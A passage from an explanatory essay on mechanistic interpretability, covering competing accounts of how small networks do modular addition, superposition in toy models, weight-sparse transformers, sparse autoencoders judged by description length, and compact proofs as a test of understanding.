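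The trick is easier to see modulo 7, where the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, 4 × 5 is the ninth power. The powers repeat every six steps, so the ninth power equals the third, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. The network's weights were the same under both analyses, so its apparent complexity came from the terms researchers had used to describe it.

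### Three years of argument about addition

The addition network has also been harder to interpret than it first seemed. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some used a different algorithm. They named the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1 o'clock, and twice 1 is 2, the right answer to 11 + 3. The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and twice 7 is 14, which is also 2 on the clock. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. A network that uses this method should therefore give less confident answers when the two numbers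 lie far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in networks whose attention was fixed rather than learned. In one such network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores that came from any one circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Using several circles made up for the weakness, raising the share of sums the network got right from 33% with one circle to 91% with three.

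*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The paper compares it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in the networks similarly narrows down the possible answers, though only approximately, and together the frequencies pick out one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

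In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined all the neurons that share a frequency as a group. Across hundreds of trained networks, those thought to use the Clock and those thought to use the Pizza had nearly identical representations, and both resembled the Pizza. The same was true of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

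He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, argue that earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons combine. In their two-layer networks, each neuron gives a noisy signal at one frequency, and the errors cancel in something like a majority vote. They also prove, for a simplified network, that the frequencies compete within each neuron. The one that starts largest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the others, so the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

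In all these accounts, the networks use waves at particular frequencies, but the accounts differ on how the neurons combine them. The original tests showed that the five frequencies mattered and that the sums of sines and cosines fitted the activations well, but a somewhat different mechanism can produce similar sums. Over three years, experts have explained in several ways how a one-layer network computes a one-line function, so a short function does not guarantee an easy or final explanation.

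### Three features in two neurons

The addition network has plenty of room for what it represents, but many networks probably do not, and saving space can make them harder to read. In interpretability research, a feature is roughly a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a quotation mark in a text. A network with one neuron per feature would be easy to read, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names.

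Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a possible cause, which is that networks store more features than they have neurons. They call this superposition. To see how it can work, suppose that two hidden neurons have to store three features, A, B and C. We can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120° from the other two:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
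|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's row and adds the results. If only A is active, the check for A gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, while the checks for B and C both give −0.5. A ReLU activation function turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the network recovers the features perfectly.

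The method fails when features occur together. If A and B are both active, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks give 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. The network detects A and B, but at half strength. If all three are active, the activations cancel and the network detects nothing. These errors hardly matter when features are rare. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 3 of every 10,000 inputs.

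Elhage and colleagues observed this trade in small ReLU networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the networks stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Larger layers could store far more features than they have neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

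The arrangement with two neurons is simple by some of the usual measures, since it uses fewer neurons than features and its activations have rank 2 instead of 3. But neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them, so neither represents a single feature. A tendency towards low rank could therefore make a network less readable if it leads the network to represent many features with few directions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from such small models.

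### Training networks to be readable

If ordinary training economises in ways that make networks hard for people to read, developers can impose a different kind of economy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

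The researchers trained the models on Python code, then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuit from a sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task.

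The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative activation for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed too. The correct prediction is stronger evidence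 that they understood the circuit than a description of examples they had already seen would be.

The more readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions. In this experiment, larger networks were easier to read than smaller ones, provided the extra weights were mostly zeros.

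The small circuits also took time to understand. The researchers worked out three in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some of their parts also had other functions elsewhere in the model. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, so finding that circuit without knowing the task in advance would probably be difficult.

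*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether the same approach can explain single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison.

### Features and description length

Developers rarely want to retrain a large model just to make it more readable, so many researchers try to put its existing activations into a more readable form. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list. If the method works, each entry corresponds to one feature, which separates the features that were in superposition.

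A translation can use few entries at a time and still be bad. If the list had a separate entry for every input, one entry would always be enough, but the list would be a catalogue of inputs and would explain nothing. A fairer measure is the total description length, which also counts the bits needed to say which entries are active and, ideally, to write down the list itself. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this principle to sparse autoencoders.

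*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare two kinds of list for image models. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can combine any entries, while the alternative groups entries into blocks that are active together. If 20 of 4,000 entries are active, identifying them takes about 178 bits. If the entries are instead grouped into 1,000 blocks of four, the 20 active entries fill five blocks, and identifying those takes about 43 bits. Blocks of two to four entries gave the shortest descriptions of the activations.

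This result makes sense if many features need more than one number. In the addition network, for example, a position on a circle needs both a sine and a cosine. A list that treats the two as unrelated features would miss the circle. Description length can reveal such a mistake, but a short code may still mean nothing to a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists several ways in which sparse autoencoders fail. For instance, they may learn duplicate features, or learn different features when training starts from different random weights.

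### Proofs as a test of understanding

People can easily think they understand a network when they don't, as happened to some extent with addition. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test of an explanation, based on whether it helps to prove that the network is accurate. Anyone can prove this by running the network on every possible input, but someone who understands how it works should be able to skip most of those runs.

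They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Attention grows about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by one, so 60 gets more than 200,000 times as much as 50. The researchers turned this explanation into computer-assisted proofs of different lengths:

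| What the proof uses | Calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tests all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing how the network's parts fit together makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof another 16-fold lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The network's actual accuracy is the same in every row.

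The explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and these cause the loss. A shorter proof omits the calculation of how they combine, so its bound has to allow for the worst case. If ten parts each have an error of 0.1, for example, the errors could add up to 1, although random errors would typically come to about 0.3. This was a problem even though the structure was very simple. In the table that controls attention, the strongest component was about 600 times as strong as the next. Gross and colleagues call the remainder structureless noise and regard it as a key obstacle to short proofs.

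Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. This method exposes the parts of a network that a tidy explanation leaves out, but it doesn't measure ease of use, because no person would follow two million calculations. People may also misuse a model that they can read in full, as the apartment-price experiments showed.

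### When the task is complicated

Addition, closing quotation marks and finding the largest number all have short solutions, but much of what large models do has none. Simon and colleagues give the example of telling dogs from cats, since nobody can write down a formula that does this from pixel values. Even a perfectly organised network for that task might have no explanation as short as the one for addition.

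Some information also cannot be compressed. A model that can give the birthplaces of a million people has to store those facts separately, because no general rule predicts them. If each person is equally likely to come from any of 1,000 towns, describing all the birthplaces takes about ten million bits. People could still understand how the model looks up a birthplace, and that might be all they want, but they could not hold the complete function in mind, however much training simplified it.

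Results from larger models suggest that existing methods explain them only partly. According to Gao and colleagues, Samuel Marks and his co-authors built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, and needed thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits for a variety of behaviours in language models that companies use. Their method has to trace each prompt separately to get a clean picture, and it doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do.

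Sparse models might help make dense ones readable. Gao and colleagues trained some alongside a dense model, with a translation between their activations at every layer. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

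Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. They also distinguish ambitious research, which aims at a complete account of a network, from pragmatic research, which seeks enough understanding to fix or monitor particular behaviours. The pragmatic aim is much more realistic for large models, and may also be enough for many scientific purposes if Sullivan is right that a rough grasp of a model can support explanation. However, a partial account could miss what matters most.

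### Do readable circuits minimise some kind of complexity?

Gao and colleagues had to force most weights to zero to get small circuits, but the addition network learned to use five frequencies without being forced to. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether deep learning minimises some precise notion of complexity among the functions that fit the data. The candidates include Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size and weight norm. They ask whether, if training does minimise one of these, the sparse features and circuits that interpretability researchers find emerge as the solution.

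For addition, there is some evidence that learning something simple makes a network readable. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorising the answers, which is why weight decay favours it, and Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not learn to generalise without some form of regularisation. McCracken and colleagues describe a proof that, in networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, the solution with the largest margin has neurons that each respond to a single frequency. For this task and this type of network, at least, a readable structure follows from a simple mathematical criterion.

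Penalising the weight norm does not favour readable structure in general. A neuron with weights of 1 and 0 copies one feature, and its norm is 1. A neuron with weights of 0.71 and 0.71 mixes two features, but its norm is also about 1. A penalty on the norm therefore does not favour the first neuron, whereas a penalty on the number of nonzero weights does. Other parts of the network may also favour one over the other. Elhage and colleagues point out that an activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage features to line up with neurons, while superposition has the opposite effect.

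Researchers cannot fully test this question until they agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues consider "cat" and "car" to be features and "cat plus car" a mixture of two, but they could not find a definition they were confident in. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition as a separate open problem. Researchers can show that training favours small weights or few frequencies in a particular network, but without a definition they cannot say in general whether it favours features that people would recognise.
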